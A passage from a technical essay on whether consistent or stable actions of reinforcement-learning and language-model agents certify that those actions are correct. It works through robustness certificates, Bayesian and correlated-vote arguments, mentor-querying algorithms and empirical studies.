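The policy with the largest radius was the worst at reaching goals, with or without an attack. With Ahmed's settings (σ of 0.10 and 500 noisy samples per state), no state can have a radius above about 0.22, so this policy was close to the maximum possible stability. It had learned by imitating another policy, and it failed because it reached states that the other policy's examples didn't cover. Among the other three policies, a larger radius went with better resistance to attack. Three policies on one small grid are limited evidence, but the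 results fit the mathematics, since the radius measures sensitivity to disturbance and an incompetent policy can be very insensitive.

Ahmed ran all these policies without smoothing, because smoothing cut the success rate without attack to about 65 percent. The radii in the table therefore don't certify the policies whose success rates appear next to them.

### From one action to a whole episode

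A delivery takes many decisions, and certifying each action does not establish how the delivery will turn out. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound on the total reward of an episode in which every observation may be off by up to ε.

One of their methods searches through the possible routes. Suppose the robot's usual route begins with the left turn at the junction and earns a return of 0.86. The junction has the smallest radius on the route, 0.029. If ε is below 0.029, no decision can change, so the return is 0.86 (assuming the same action always has the same result). If ε is 0.035, the robot might turn right instead. The search follows this branch, computes new radii along it, and adds another branch wherever a decision could change. If all the other radii exceed 0.035, there are only two possible routes, and the lower bound is the worse return, 0.84. Because the number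 of branches can grow exponentially, Wu and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for long episodes or large sets of actions.

A method that needs less computation runs many complete episodes with fresh noise at every step and ranks their returns. The median return under attack is at least as high as the return at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) of this ranking, where H is the number of steps. For the same ε and σ, the guarantee is much weaker for longer episodes. With σ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, the bound is the 16th percentile for 100 steps but about the 2nd percentile for 400. This method also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to what the agent does.

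Both bounds apply to the environment's reward function, which is the training reward. A delivery robot whose training reward ignores vases could therefore be certified for a high total reward and still break a vase on every trip.

Later methods have tightened these bounds and extended them to other disturbances. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, criticize Wu and colleagues' bound as loose. Their own method relies on the fact that noise makes disturbed and clean observations hard to tell apart. If σ is 0.1 and the disturbance has size 0.05, the distributions of noisy clean and noisy disturbed observations overlap by about 80 percent, so the disturbance has at most a 20 percent chance of changing the course of the episode. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the policy averages 0.86 without the disturbance, it must still average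 at least 0.66 with it. Mu and colleagues refine this reasoning by solving an optimization problem for the lowest average return compatible with the overlap. They also certify policies against changes to a limited number of the agent's actions.

An average can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore bound a different quantity:

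(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β below 0

For small β, this is approximately the average return minus a penalty for its variance. A robot that always earns 0.8 has a lower average than one that earns 1 in nine deliveries out of ten and 0 in the tenth, which averages 0.9. But with β at −5, the measure is 0.8 for the first robot and only 0.45 for the second. Li and colleagues found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, but that the bounds fell when the agents became too conservative.

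Like Mu and colleagues, they assume the whole disturbance falls on the first observation. Their reason is that an early disturbance influences everything after it. But a camera with a lasting fault disturbs every observation.

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, allow for disturbances at every step by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. In one of their examples, an agent starts at position 1 and always moves forward by its observed position. Each step earns the old position plus the move, which is also the new position. Without errors, the agent earns 2 and then 4, for a total of 6. Now suppose each observation can be off by 0.5:

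- The first move lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the new position lie between 1.5 and 2.5.
- The agent then observes a position between 1 and 3 and moves by that amount, so the second reward lies between 2.5 and 5.5.
- The total lies between 4 and 8, and the certificate guarantees an average of at least 4 even if the environment adds random variation that averages out to zero.

The method works for continuous actions, such as steering angles. But in a real task it needs a model of the environment, which the agent has to learn from experience, and errors in that model weaken the guarantee.

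### Compounding errors and delayed disasters

Even a low error rate per step can produce a high error rate per episode. If mistakes are independent, an agent that chooses correctly in 99 percent of steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would have to choose correctly in 99.95 percent of steps.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If they all occur in the same 1 percent of deliveries, the other 99 percent have none. Some mistakes also do little harm. For example, a robot that steps the wrong way in an empty corridor loses only two moves if it turns round. But one mistake can also lead to others, and Yang and colleagues warn that the effects can cascade over a long episode.

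Confidence in a certificate shrinks in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' search, each radius is wrong with probability α, and they calculate the confidence in the final bound as (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the number of states in the search where an attack is possible. With α at 1 percent and 100 such states, the confidence is again 37 percent. Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty for errors in the learned model, proportional to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, where δ is the probability of a model error and T is the number of steps. With δ at 1 percent and 100 steps, the penalty is 63 percent of its maximum.

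Some mistakes can no longer be corrected by the time they become visible. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 10 and 200 levels of CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin while avoiding lava, and tested them on new levels. After a badly judged jump, the agent lands in the lava a few steps later, and nothing it does in mid-air can prevent this. If all mid-air actions lead to the same outcome, they all count as correct, so a test of the agent's choices during the fall would miss the mistake, which was the decision to jump. A stability certificate for that decision would only guarantee that the agent also jumps when the image is slightly different.

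Kenton and colleagues also used a simpler grid world, where the agent reaches the lava exactly one step after the wrong move. Averaging the Q-values of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced disasters there, as did adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves. In CoinRun, combining five agents made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the delay between a wrong move and the disaster is longer in CoinRun. In support of this, they found that the five agents' value estimates predicted a disaster much better one step ahead than ten steps ahead.

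### Certificates built from outcomes

Counting failed episodes avoids these difficulties, because a failure counts no matter which step caused it or how long it took to appear. GS and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in every test setting and required the upper bound on its failure rate to be at most 5 percent. For each type of noise, they adjusted the bounds so that those for all nine combinations of noise levels would hold simultaneously with 90 percent confidence.

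In one test by GS and colleagues, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while keeping its total safety cost within a budget. Without noise, a policy trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, reached the goal in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 10.6 percent of them, with an upper bound of 11.3 percent, so it failed certification. A second policy, trained with a limit on safety costs, passed, failing in 2.9 percent of episodes. The table shows what happened when they disturbed the observations.

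| Disturbance of observations | PPO: goal missed | PPO: budget exceeded | PPO: total failures | Cost-limited policy: total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Small and bounded (0.06) | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Gaussian noise (0.05) | 4.8% | 25.6% | 29.0% | 38.9% |
| Gaussian noise (0.10) | 30.9% | 23.2% | 45.8% | 67.4% |

Total failures are lower than the sum of the two kinds because some episodes failed in both ways.

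Under the small disturbance, the PPO policy's results hardly changed. A test that looked only for changes would have found nothing wrong with it, although it broke the safety budget in about one episode in ten. Gaussian noise had a much larger effect, and it hurt the policy that had passed more than the one that had failed. A certificate for quiet conditions therefore doesn't carry over to noisy ones. (The 0.06 and 0.05 in the table are probably not on the same scale, since uniform noise of 0.05, which is also bounded, raised PPO's failure rate to 25.5 percent.)

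Outcome certificates also have limits. The count gives a failure rate for whole episodes, but it doesn't identify which of the robot's decisions to distrust. That requires a score for each decision, which can have its own guarantee if past outcomes determine the threshold for acting. A valid bound can also be too loose to be useful. With slight noise in its motors, the PPO policy earned an average reward of 26, but GS and colleagues could guarantee only that the average was at least −274, because their formula has to allow for a very wide range of possible rewards.

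The verdict also depends on what the client counts as a failure. GS and colleagues set the safety budget at 100, although the cost-limited policy had trained with a limit of 25. Across the settings with small bounded disturbances, the upper bound on that policy's failure rate averages 3.3 percent with a budget of 100 and 47.5 percent with a budget of 25.

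## The argument from stability to correctness, and the assumptions it needs

When 50 altered versions of a situation all produce "turn left", it is tempting to conclude that left is correct. The argument for this conclusion has two premises:

1. One action is correct throughout the neighborhood.
2. The agent's errors vary from state to state.

If the agent were wrong about the junction, its mistakes would differ from one state to the next, and so would its 50 answers. The answers all match, so the agent is probably right. Similarly, we tend to believe an account that several witnesses give independently, because mistaken people rarely arrive at the same false story.

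Strong enough assumptions make the conclusion almost certain. Suppose the robot can only turn left or right, and has an 80 percent chance of choosing the correct turn in each of the 50 states, independently of the others. Fifty correct turns are then (0.8/0.2)⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as 50 wrong ones.

### Is one action correct throughout the neighborhood?

If the first premise is true, 50 matching answers are either all correct or all wrong. We learn more when answers differ, because at least one of them must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) bases a testing method on this asymmetry. The method is to find a rule that correct answers must obey, even if nobody knows what those answers are, and then search for violations.

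Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions and had Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, evaluate the equivalent boards. In 0.6 percent of cases, its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), so at least one evaluation in each of those cases was wrong. Consistent evaluations don't show that the engine was right, because it could misjudge every version of a position in the same way. Random sampling also missed many failures, since an evolutionary search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many.

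The first premise is a claim about the task, so the policy's actions can't establish it. The engineer can defend the premise when the lighting gets dimmer, but to defend it when the position changes, the engineer has to know where the correct action changes.

### How much a stable answer should raise our confidence

The second premise can't be true in its strong form. An agent that erred independently in 20 percent of states would give 50 correct answers in a row in only one of every 70,000 neighborhoods. If unanimous neighborhoods are common, errors must cluster, with none in some neighborhoods and many in others.

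The argument can make do with a weaker premise, which is that wrong actions are less often stable than correct ones. (A stable action here is one that the agent chooses throughout the neighborhood.) Bayes' rule tells us how much this is worth. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 800 are correct, and 95 percent of the correct ones are stable. If 30 percent of the 200 wrong ones are also stable, the engineer sees 760 + 60 = 820 stable decisions, and 760 of them, or 92.7 percent, are correct. In general, if w is the share of wrong actions that are stable,

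P(correct | stable) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × w)

| Share of wrong actions that are stable (w) | Chance that a stable action is correct | Chance that an unstable action is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.7% | 22.2% |
| 90% | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| 98% | 79.5% | 90.9% |

Before the test, the chance that the action was correct was 80 percent. If 90 percent of wrong actions are stable, passing the test adds less than one percentage point. If 98 percent are, passing should slightly lower the engineer's confidence that the action is correct. The test is uninformative when exactly 95 percent of wrong actions are stable, the same as for correct actions. For a pass to give the engineer 99 percent confidence, at most 3.8 percent of the agent's wrong actions could be stable.

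The argument therefore depends on w, which the engineer can't measure without knowing which actions are wrong. The value of w depends on why the agent makes mistakes. If an agent's value estimates for left and right are nearly equal, a small error in one may make it choose wrongly, and a slight change of position can correct the choice. An agent that has learned a wrong rule will apply it everywhere. Wrong actions can even be more stable than correct ones, because a correct agent has to switch actions at the boundaries in its task, while an agent following a crude rule may never switch.

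Fluri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 5 percent of cases, it denied bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. The model was far more consistent on bail decisions than on forecasting. They suspect this is because each case had only a few features, so a simple rule could cover every case. They add that the decisions were not necessarily correct.

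Some measured values of w are available for language-model agents, although they come from repeated runs on the same question, not from neighboring states. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions and called a question consistent if the ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions. Consistent questions accounted for 61 percent of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 25 percent of those of Llama 3.1 70B. As expected, consistency was a weaker sign of correctness for Claude. Its accuracy was 81.5 percent on all questions and 86.4 percent on consistent ones, while Llama's was 73.7 and 82.3 percent. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports that on 21 of 94 questions, an agent was right in at most a fifth of its runs but gave the same answer in at least 60 percent of them.

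The two premises are also hard to satisfy together. A smaller neighborhood makes the first one safer, because one action is more likely to be correct everywhere within two centimeters than within two meters. But within two centimeters almost any network will choose the same action throughout, whether it is right or wrong, so w rises toward 100 percent. A wider neighborhood gives wrong actions more chances to change, but is also more likely to contain states that require different actions.

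### Why neighboring states are not independent witnesses

The engineer's 50 answers all come from the same network weights, applied to almost identical inputs. Whatever the network failed to learn in training is missing in all 50 cases, so the answers are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

Statisticians measure this kind of redundancy by converting correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

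effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. The votes count as n separate votes when ρ is 0 and as a single vote when ρ is 1. For any value in between, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many voters we add.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided only 2.18 effective votes. Item difficulty explained less than 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of these, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would have been right on 99.99 percent.

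These were different models from seven families, whereas neighboring states share a single network. The closest comparison comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At 0.53, the engineer's 50 answers would be worth 1.85 independent votes, and a million answers would be worth 1.89.

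The evidence is mixed on whether judges from the same family share more errors than judges from different families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges and found that those from the same family shared slightly fewer errors on one dataset and more on another. They also caution that the effective number describes how much information is lost and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

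If a network has a stability certificate and one action is correct throughout the certified radius, the agent is either right everywhere within that radius or wrong everywhere. The correlation ρ is then 1, so we don't have to estimate it, and any number of matching answers counts as only one answer.

Correlated answers can also make statistical comparisons misleading. Suppose the engineer tests two agents at 200 junctions, with 50 altered states each. That gives 10,000 answers per agent, but the number of junctions is the safer sample size for judging whether a difference between the agents could be due to chance. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, the difference was significant when the test counted every judge's vote separately but not when it counted each example once.

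Better agents don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies, each 91 to 93 percent accurate, had an error correlation of 0.56. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models made different mistakes. An engineer who wants a second source of evidence should therefore look for one that is likely to fail differently, such as a floor plan or a person who works in the building.

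### The same answers under a different goal

The engineer can't certify that an action is correct by querying the policy, no matter how many states they query. We can prove this by keeping the policy fixed and changing the intended goal, which can change the correct action without changing the policy's answers.

Let π be any policy and s any state with at least two available actions. A test may query π in any number of states, choosing each query based on earlier results. It then either certifies π(s) as correct or does not.

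1. Suppose the test certifies π(s), and that π(s) really is correct for the intended goal.
2. Choose a different action b. Replace the intended goal with one that gives a reward of M for taking b in state s and no reward for anything else.
3. Under the new goal, an agent that takes π(s) can earn a reward only by returning to s later and taking b. This takes at least one extra step, so π(s) is worth at most γ times as much as b, and the gap between them is at least (1 − γ)M. If M is greater than ε/(1 − γ), the gap exceeds the tolerance ε and π(s) is incorrect.
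4. The policy hasn't changed, so every query returns the same answer as before. The test certifies π(s) again, and this time it is wrong.

A test that uses random sampling does no better, since it certifies π(s) with the same probability under both goals. Inspecting the network's weights or the training reward doesn't help either, because neither differs between the two goals.

The replacement goal in the proof is artificial, but realistic ones have the same effect. Suppose the addresses on the office parcels turn out to be return addresses. On the grid of four columns and three rows, the agent that was always correct now carries parcels back to their senders, yet its consistency scores are unchanged. For example, in column 3 of the middle row with a west label, it still goes left, although the parcel now belongs in the east office.

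A sensible engineer can rule out such a reading of the labels by asking the mailroom staff, and the proof doesn't imply that all goals are equally plausible. But the staff's knowledge of the labels is evidence that no query to the policy can supply. Queries can't supply the numbers in the Bayes calculation either. The 80 percent, the 95 percent and w all describe how the policy relates to the intended goal, so changing the goal changes them even though the policy's answers stay the same.

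### What one checked state can establish

Suppose someone who knows the building confirms that left is correct in one of the 50 states. If the same action is correct throughout the neighborhood, the 50 matching answers are either all correct or all wrong, so this one check shows that they are all correct. Consistency is useful here because it lets us extend a checked answer to the other 49 states.

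The assumption that one action is correct everywhere nearby is rather rigid, though. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a more gradual one, which they call *local generalization*. They imagine a mentor who can say what to do in any state. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, after taking action a in state s. Local generalization holds if there is a constant L such that, for any two states s and s′,

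|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′)

Both terms on the left are about acting in state s, but the first uses the mentor's advice for s and the second uses the advice for s′. Suppose L is 0.1 per meter and the mentor has told the robot to keep left at a spot near the stairs. If the robot also keeps left at a point 20 centimeters away, its risk of falling is at most 0.02 higher than if it had asked the mentor again there.

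We can apply the same idea to Q*, the value of an action for the intended goal. If the mentor's choice is always the best one, copying it to a state at distance d loses at most L·d, so the copied action is correct there as long as d is no more than ε/L. This distance depends on the task. On our grid, the worst case is a robot one step from the right office that steps away from it and loses 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17, so the smallest L that works is 0.17 per cell. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, a checked answer carries over only 0.29 cells, which isn't enough to reach any other state.

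Local generalization starts from one answer known to be correct and concludes that the same action is nearly correct a short distance away. The argument from agreement instead infers that a policy's unchecked answers are correct because many of them agree. Local generalization works even if the policy is erratic, because it doesn't use the policy's own answers. A single check at a junction where the parcel belongs to the right is enough to show that the robot that always turns left makes mistakes.

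### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

Someone has to supply the first checked answer, and the agent can't always get it by trial and error. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, for example, an unaided agent can check an action only by taking it, and it can't undo the action afterward. Querying the policy in 50 versions of the starting state would show which action the agent would take, but not how it would turn out.

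An agent can avoid the problem by asking a mentor who knows the answer, but constant supervision takes a lot of the mentor's time, so the agent should ask only when it needs to. Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone doesn't make this possible. Their example divides a range of states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and which one it is doesn't depend on the other sections. Both actions are safe at the borders, so the risk rises and falls gradually, as local generalization requires.

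Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent faces a million randomly chosen states but can ask the mentor only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least nine out of ten sections. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is therefore roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been safe in every state.

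The agent also needs the mentor's behavior to follow a pattern that it can learn. With this further assumption, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an algorithm that works as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state, and an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of states in which the mentor recommended that same action, and finds the nearest one.
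3. If the nearest one is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says, and adds the state and the advice to its record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. At random moments it also asks the mentor in familiar states, to improve the learning algorithm.

The second step requires that the mentor chose the proposed action in a nearby state, so familiarity alone isn't enough. If the algorithm proposes "left" near a state where the mentor chose "right", the agent can't count that state in favor of going left.

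The proof combines two bounds. The learning algorithm limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The distance check limits the loss from each difference, because the mentor recommended the same action in a state no further away than the threshold. By local generalization, that loss is at most L times the threshold. A smaller threshold reduces the maximum loss from each mistake but requires the agent to ask more questions.

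Plaut and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and then act separately. Some earlier work instead compared the agent with an ideal policy in the states that the agent reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its actions there are equally bad. Under Plaut and colleagues' definition, its regret grows by one unit for every step that the mentor spends in Heaven.

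This regret has two parts. The agent may choose worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and it may end up in worse states. To control the second part, Plaut and colleagues also apply local generalization to state transitions. If following the mentor's advice for a nearby state has nearly the same effect as following the mentor's advice for the current one, an agent that copies advice over short distances will stay close to the mentor's path.

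Their main theorem is that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time. Over T steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The average regret per step and the share of steps with a question therefore both approach zero. This holds even if mistakes are irreversible and nobody ever resets the agent to its starting point.

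The theorem rests on several assumptions besides local generalization:

- A mentor is available at every step and answers before the agent acts. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that can't produce every possible pattern of answers. An example is the class of policies that switch from left to right at a single point along a corridor.
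- For some classes, including that one, the states must also not be too concentrated in a few places.
- The agent observes the state completely and computes distances between states exactly. It doesn't need to know L.

The algorithm's slow learning is a practical weakness. If one number describes a state, the formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3 percent of steps. The share rises to 10 percent with two numbers and 53 percent with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

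The agent in this theorem never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor, so the proof about swapped goals doesn't apply to it. If the addresses on the parcels are really return addresses, a mentor who knows this will give different advice, and so the agent will behave differently.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe fallback. At each step, the agent either commits, meaning it follows a policy it has already learned, or abstains and earns exactly 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

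The checked state in this model is perfectly familiar, and committing there is known to earn a positive reward. Liaw and Plaut also assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the reward is 0.8 in the familiar state and L is 0.2, the reward at distance d is at least 0.8 − 0.2d. This is positive at any distance below 4, so committing is certain to be better than abstaining there.

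Further out, the agent has to experiment, and the algorithm keeps the experiments affordable:

1. It draws a boundary around the familiar state at a distance of ln T, and always abstains beyond it. For a million steps, the boundary is at 13.8.
2. It divides the region inside into small cells and keeps the average reward from committing in each.
3. It commits in a cell until the average is so low that, even after allowing for chance and for variation within the cell, committing there must do harm. From then on, it abstains in that cell.

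With the numbers above, the worst reward near the boundary is about −2, so the agent can make mistakes but not ruinous ones. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the states come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's regret, measured here against the best choice in every state, also grows more slowly than time. This agent has to know L in advance, unlike the agent with a mentor.

The argument requires some states to lie close to checked ones. Liaw and Plaut consider a case in which every state lies at distance T from the checked one, and compare two possible reward functions. Under the first, committing always earns 1. Under the second, it earns 1 − L·T, which is a large loss when T is large. An agent that always abstains observes the same thing in both cases, and if the first is true it gives up a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that commits even once risks a loss proportional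 to T. No algorithm can do well under both, for much the same reason that no consistency test can tell two intended goals apart.

Without a mentor, the agent learns about the goal only from the rewards it receives when it commits. Those rewards must therefore reflect the intended goal, or the agent may learn to keep committing where doing so causes harm.

### When the agent can't measure similarity

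Both theorems require the agent to measure distances between states correctly, and real agents can't do this reliably. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

They argue that the assumption is nevertheless less demanding than it looks. Their example is a 3-millimeter and a 3.1-millimeter spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, local generalization might fail when distance is based on size alone, but it could hold for a description of the X-ray that places the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, as long as it can tell how far the current state is from the nearest recorded one.

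This defense works only if the agent's detector measures distance in a description that separates states requiring different actions. Such a description exists for almost any task, but Plaut lists it as an open question whether standard detectors use one. In one video game, several of them did no better than chance at identifying when to ask for help.

The harm from a faulty detector depends on the fault. If it reports distances up to three times too short, the limit on the loss from each mistake triples, but the argument otherwise holds. If it leaves out the address label, it may report a distance of nearly zero between two states that require opposite turns. The robot will then treat its current state as familiar, and no value of L small enough to be useful will bound the loss.

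Even with perfect measurement, some dangers don't fit the assumption that outcomes change gradually between similar states. Plaut points out that a near miss and a collision are very similar situations, although only the collision is irreparable. At the top of a staircase, two centimeters may separate stopping from falling. L would have to be very large to cover such a case, and the mentor's advice would then carry over to almost no other position.

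## What experiments show about stability and correctness

Whether 50 matching answers should raise the engineer's confidence depends on w, the share of an agent's wrong actions that are stable. Several research groups have compared consistency with correctness directly. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the groups asked two different questions.

Someone choosing between agents wants to know whether more consistent agents are more accurate on average. The engineer at the junction already has an agent, and wants to know which of its decisions to trust. A score can be excellent for the first purpose and useless for the second. Suppose three agents make 100 decisions each:

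| Agent | Consistency of every decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90 |
| B | 80% | 70 |
| C | 60% | 50 |

Ranking the agents by consistency puts them in the right order. But each agent's mistakes are exactly as consistent as its successes, so the consistency score doesn't distinguish mistakes from successes.

### Measuring how well a score separates right from wrong

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is therefore 0.5 for every agent in the table, the same as guessing.

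If the score has only two values, stable and unstable, the AUROC follows from two numbers:

AUROC = ½ + (s − w)/2

If 95 percent of correct actions and 30 percent of wrong actions are stable, using stability to tell correct actions from wrong ones gives an AUROC of 0.825. If 90 percent of the wrong actions are stable, the AUROC falls to 0.525. For the robot that always turns left, every action is stable, whether correct or wrong, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as chance.

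The AUROC formula doesn't include the agent's accuracy, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Suppose 95 percent of correct actions (s) and 30 percent of wrong actions (w) are stable. Then 93 percent of stable actions are correct if the agent is right in 80 percent of its decisions, but only 44 percent are correct if it is right in 20 percent.

Pooling all 300 decisions in the table raises the AUROC to 0.71, because correct decisions are more likely to come from agent A and wrong ones from agent C. An engineer who deployed agent A because of that figure would still be unable to spot its ten mistakes.

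### Do more consistent models score better?

Ng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models, with 3,222 classifiers that recognized images, rated product reviews or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The test data came from a different source than the training data, in more than 100 combinations. For example, a network trained on reviews of one kind of product might have to rate reviews of another. They averaged each network's majority share over the whole test set and used a straight line to predict its accuracy from that average.

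The predictions were often very good. On images, the fitted line explained 89 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.892) when the neighbors came from a random mix of standard image alterations. R² was only 0.361 with flips and crops, and 0.303 with erased patches. So the same score on the same task can predict accuracy well or poorly, depending on how the neighbors are made. The size of the neighborhood also mattered. In a test on toy reviews, the correlation rose and then fell as more of each text was altered.

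On product reviews, R² reached 0.972 for networks that had already learned from large amounts of general text and 0.662 for simpler networks trained from scratch. Text based on clinical notes, which resembled none of the training data, was much harder, and R² for the simpler networks never exceeded 0.213.

Two features of the study limit its usefulness to the engineer. One altered copy per example worked nearly as well as 100, but shrinking the test set from 2,000 examples to 10 weakened the correlation. Since a single copy reveals almost nothing about a single example, the method must work by averaging over many examples. Ng and colleagues also trained some networks on partly random labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies. They expect this to make a network both less consistent and less accurate, which could produce some of the correlation even if consistency and accuracy were otherwise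 unrelated.

A companion study, *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022), compared 150 image classifiers on eight test sets. The neighbors were copies of each image rotated by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn, or converted to grayscale. A classifier scored 0 if it gave the original and the copy different labels, and √(p·p′) if it gave them the same label, where p was its confidence for the original and p′ its confidence for the copy. The average score correlated strongly with accuracy, with coefficients above 0.9 for rotation and above 0.84 for grayscale (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

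This score rises with confidence as well as agreement. Matching labels with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.6, while matching labels with full confidence score 1. Deng and colleagues also tried a measure of how much the classifier's output probabilities changed, which doesn't give separate weight to confidence. It correlated strongly with accuracy on one of four test sets (−0.861, with more change going with lower accuracy), but on the other three the correlation was between −0.297 and 0.131. Much of the first score's strong result may therefore be due to confidence.

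For individual classifiers, accuracy and the score also rose and fell together from one test set to another. An engineer could use the score to notice that an agent is doing worse in a new building, but not to tell at which junctions it is doing worse.

For agents built on language models, the evidence across models is thinner and more mixed. Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, gave three models ten software-repair tasks each, with five attempts per task. The less a model's behavior varied between attempts, the more often it succeeded:

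| Model | Variation between attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 32.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0% | 4% |

Claude was both the most consistent model and the best, yet in 71 percent of its failures, Mehta found the same wrong assumption in every attempt.

Consistency can fail even to rank models by success rate. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, analyzed 9,191 attempts at software tasks by six systems. They trained a model to predict success from 12 features of an attempt, such as its length and its share of editing steps, and checked whether the same features drove the prediction from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o and an agent built on Llama 405B solved similar shares of their tasks, 25 and 26 percent, but their consistency scores were 0.814 and 0.071.

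The size of that gap depends a lot on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six systems fell between 0.28 and 0.54. GPT-4o also had only 116 attempts. The comparison is still a useful warning because two agents with the same success rate got very different scores.

### Region sizes in the Taxi problem

Among experiments with reinforcement learning agents, the one by Elashkin and Grumberg comes closest to the engineer's test. The table adds a fifth decision, the half-trained agent's pickup, to the four from Taxi that we have already seen:

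| Stage | Action | Region | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Drive north into a wall | 9 states | No |
| Half-trained | Pick up the passenger | 3 states | Yes |
| Half-trained | Drive north, away from the passenger | 1 state | No |
| Fully trained | Pick up the passenger | 3 states | Yes |
| Fully trained | Drive south toward the passenger | 125 states | Yes |

There are six ways to pair a correct action with a wrong one. The correct action has the larger region in four of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. In the other two, the untrained agent's collision with the wall has a larger region than a correct pickup. Five hand-picked decisions from three different policies can't establish a rate, but these two pairs show where region size can mislead.

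The pickup's region is small because the action is right in only three connected states, whereas driving south is right across much of the grid. We want to know whether the region matches the set of states where the action is right, and we can't determine that from its size.

We can check the match on the office grid, which has four columns and three rows. With a west parcel, going left is a best move in the nine states in columns 2, 3 and 4, but it is never a best move with an east parcel.

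| | Agent that is always correct | Robot that always goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Size of region | 6 states | 22 states |
| States in the region where left is a best move | 6 of 6 | 9 of 22 |
| States where left is a best move that the region includes | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

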